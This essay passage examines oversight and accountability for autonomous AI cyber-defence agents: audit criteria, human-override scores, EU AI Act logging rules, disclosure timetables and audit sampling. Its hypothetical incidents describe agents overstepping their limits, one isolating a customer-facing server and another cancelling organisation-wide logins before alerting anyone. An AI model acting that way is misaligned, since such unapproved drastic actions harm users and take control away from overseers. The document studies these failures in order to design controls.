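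- **Recovery:** staff must rehearse the rollback for every reversible action and write a fallback plan for every high-impact one.
- **Safe halt:** staff must be able to stop the agent through at least two independent channels, and stopping it must reduce its access.

After an incident, an auditor gives a pass or a fail on four points: whether the action was within the declared limits, whether enough evidence survived, whether a person could have intervened, and whether the system could recover. Kang and colleagues work through two hypothetical failures.

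In one example, an agent sees software renaming files in bulk on an important server, mistakes it for ransomware and cuts the server off, which disrupts a service that customers use. The renaming was part of an approved migration. The incident fails on limits, because nobody had told the agent about the migration, but passes on the other three points. Kang and colleagues would limit the agent to giving advice whenever it lacks information about planned changes, and would require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates a machine.

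In the other incident, a clock drifts during maintenance, so employees' time-based login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failures for an attack and cancels logins across the organisation. The agent's failures here concern limits and human intervention, since it alerted people only after it had acted. The remedy is to require approval from two people before the agent can cancel logins on that scale.

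The first failure passes the human intervention check even though nobody prevented it, because the check requires only that a person could have stepped in quickly enough. The evidence check passes if 95 per cent of the required items survive, so if 20 items are required, one can be missing, and it could be the command that caused the damage.

Kang and colleagues also offer a formula for how heavily the responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

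L = α × [outside the limits] + β × (1 − P) + γ × [due-care conditions broken]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time, and policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. The formula is meant to guide an investigation, not to calculate damages. If the hospital had approved the repair in advance, the operator had met the due-care conditions, and an engineer could have stepped in on nine nights out of ten, L would be 0.1β. In fact, nobody had approved the repair, nobody was watching, and the agent kept no log, so L takes its maximum value, α + β + γ.

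The proposal remains untested. Kang and colleagues did not measure any working security team, and the passes and fails in their two stories follow from the assumptions they built in. The organisation under audit can adjust the pass marks, so it could set them generously. The proposal also assumes that whoever sets the agent's limits has authority over the machines. An uninvited operator could declare the hospital's gateway to be within its agent's limits without having any authority over it.

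### Too fast to stop

A person would have had eight minutes to stop the hospital repair, and some defences finish in under a second. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that autonomous defences often lack a real-time override by design, because speed is their selling point, and therefore score poorly on human control.

The paper's score runs from 0 to 1, with 30 per cent of the weight on override and the rest on understanding, prediction, time to intervene and audit. Every government defence tool that could be found publicly left each action to a human analyst, so the paper scored a hypothetical autonomous tool with a working kill switch. That tool scored 0.95 on override and 0.91 overall, but these figures illustrate an argument and are not measurements of a real system.

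If the invented system had no override, its overall score would fall to 0.625. The pass mark is 0.875 when a target is 85 per cent likely to be civilian, and higher for a hospital. These numbers are all illustrative. The system's pass was fragile even with the kill switch, because three instances of a language model rated it at only 0.80 to 0.82.

Nayak and colleagues suggest that defences may need a separate standard, with more weight on audit and prediction and less on override. That would suit designers of fast systems, but even an excellent audit can't restore a crashed gateway. The ability to undo an action is a better substitute for override. An agent could reasonably block a connection in half a second if the hospital could unblock it a minute later, but it should not delete a database that quickly, even if it logs the deletion thoroughly.

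### What European law will require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to guidance from the aai-institute, deployers must also report serious incidents.

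These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant start date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

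Most autonomous defenders will probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives the example of AI that watches a power grid's networks for intruders, which it classes as not high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the Commission's draft guidelines as clearly separating safety components from cybersecurity components. A regulator might treat an agent that changes a gateway differently, because it does much more than watch, but its purpose is still cybersecurity.

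Volunteers may also fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for deployers. The definition of a deployer, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, excludes people who use AI in a "personal non-professional activity". Alexey, who altered MikroTik routers in his own time, might well not have counted as a deployer if he had used an agent. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so many state agents would be exempt.

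Where the duty does apply, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, as Zhao notes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary event logs miss failures of delegation and oversight. For example, a log might show that a supervisor clicked "approve" at 03:11 but not whether the supervisor understood the request. Two technical standards on logging were close to completion in September 2026 and may fill some of these gaps.

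### Whom to tell, and when

The people who need to hear about the hospital repair don't all need the same information at the same time. The operator could follow this timetable:

| Recipient | When | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Affected owner | Before the repair if possible, otherwise within an hour | The full record, including the fact that intruders had got in |
| Software maker | Within a day | The flaw and how attackers use it, without the hospital's name |
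| National response team | A first notice within 24 hours, details within 72 | Signs of the attack that other organisations can look for |
| Oversight body | A hash the same night, the full record within 72 hours, a final report within 30 days | Everything, including the operator's identity and any complaints |
| Public | Totals every three months, technical details 30 days after a patch | The number of repairs, failures and complaints, and later the flaw |

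The steps at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days follow the incident reporting that Kang and colleagues propose. For a state, the oversight body could be the legislative committee that receives the 72-hour notice of an authorised deployment. Private operators currently have no such body, so a registry or a hospital association would have to serve as one.

The delays for the public come from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a patch and then publishes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. These limits apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, and until then the limit is 90 days. Full technical details generally wait until 30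 days after the patch so that users have time to install it.

For a flaw that attackers are already using, like the hospital's, the target drops to seven days, with up to seven more if the maker is working on a fix and asks for time. If a maker does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. A hospital whose passwords may be in criminal hands can't wait that long, so an operator that can't reach the hospital should ask the national response team to try the same day.

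Each of these delays has a reason and a time limit, and somebody outside the company knows about the flaw throughout. The delays protect users from attackers who might exploit the flaw. Delaying the admission of an uninvited repair also protects the operator from complaints, so an operator will always be able to find a reason to delay. The operator should therefore be free to withhold details of the flaw for a time, but it should report the repair without delay, except while it looks for a way to contact the hospital without the intruder overhearing.

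The operator also should not wait for the maker before warning the hospital. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. Some of the reports were recent, but many users remain exposed long after the maker learns of a flaw.

Criminals could use a list of repaired gateways to learn which hospitals had weak defences and which flaw to try on the others. Leaving out names may not be enough, since people nearby could recognise "a 200-bed hospital on the coast". The public totals should therefore cover enough repairs that nobody can pick out a single hospital.

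An operator also shouldn't keep sensitive details forever. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log whose owner can permanently erase the encrypted contents of old entries without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers only a digest of the contents. After an erasure, an auditor can still confirm that the agent made a decision at 03:14 and what it decided, but can't recover a patient's name in the file. An operator could misuse this to erase evidence of its own mistakes, citing privacy as the reason. The hospital should therefore have its full copy before any erasure, and nobody should erase anything while a complaint is open.

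### Somebody has to read it

An operator could follow the whole timetable and still answer to nobody if the oversight body files the records without reading them. Reading only a few would not be much better. If an operator submits 300 repairs and six of them broke something, an auditor who reads 15 records at random has about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six. Reading 100 raises the chance to about 91 per cent, but that is a lot of work for a small office.

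Careful reading can also fail to catch altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered records in a single place, the AI reader that best distinguished altered copies from clean ones flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent. Auditors should let software compare each record with the second account, and spend their own time on the mismatches and the complaints.

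Owners who never connected a fault with the agent's repair won't complain about it, so an auditor should also telephone some owners at random and ask whether anything stopped working the week of the repair. Fifteen calls might take an afternoon. If the answers suggest that repairs are causing faults, the auditor needs the power to suspend the agent that night, since otherwise the operator can read the findings and deploy it again.
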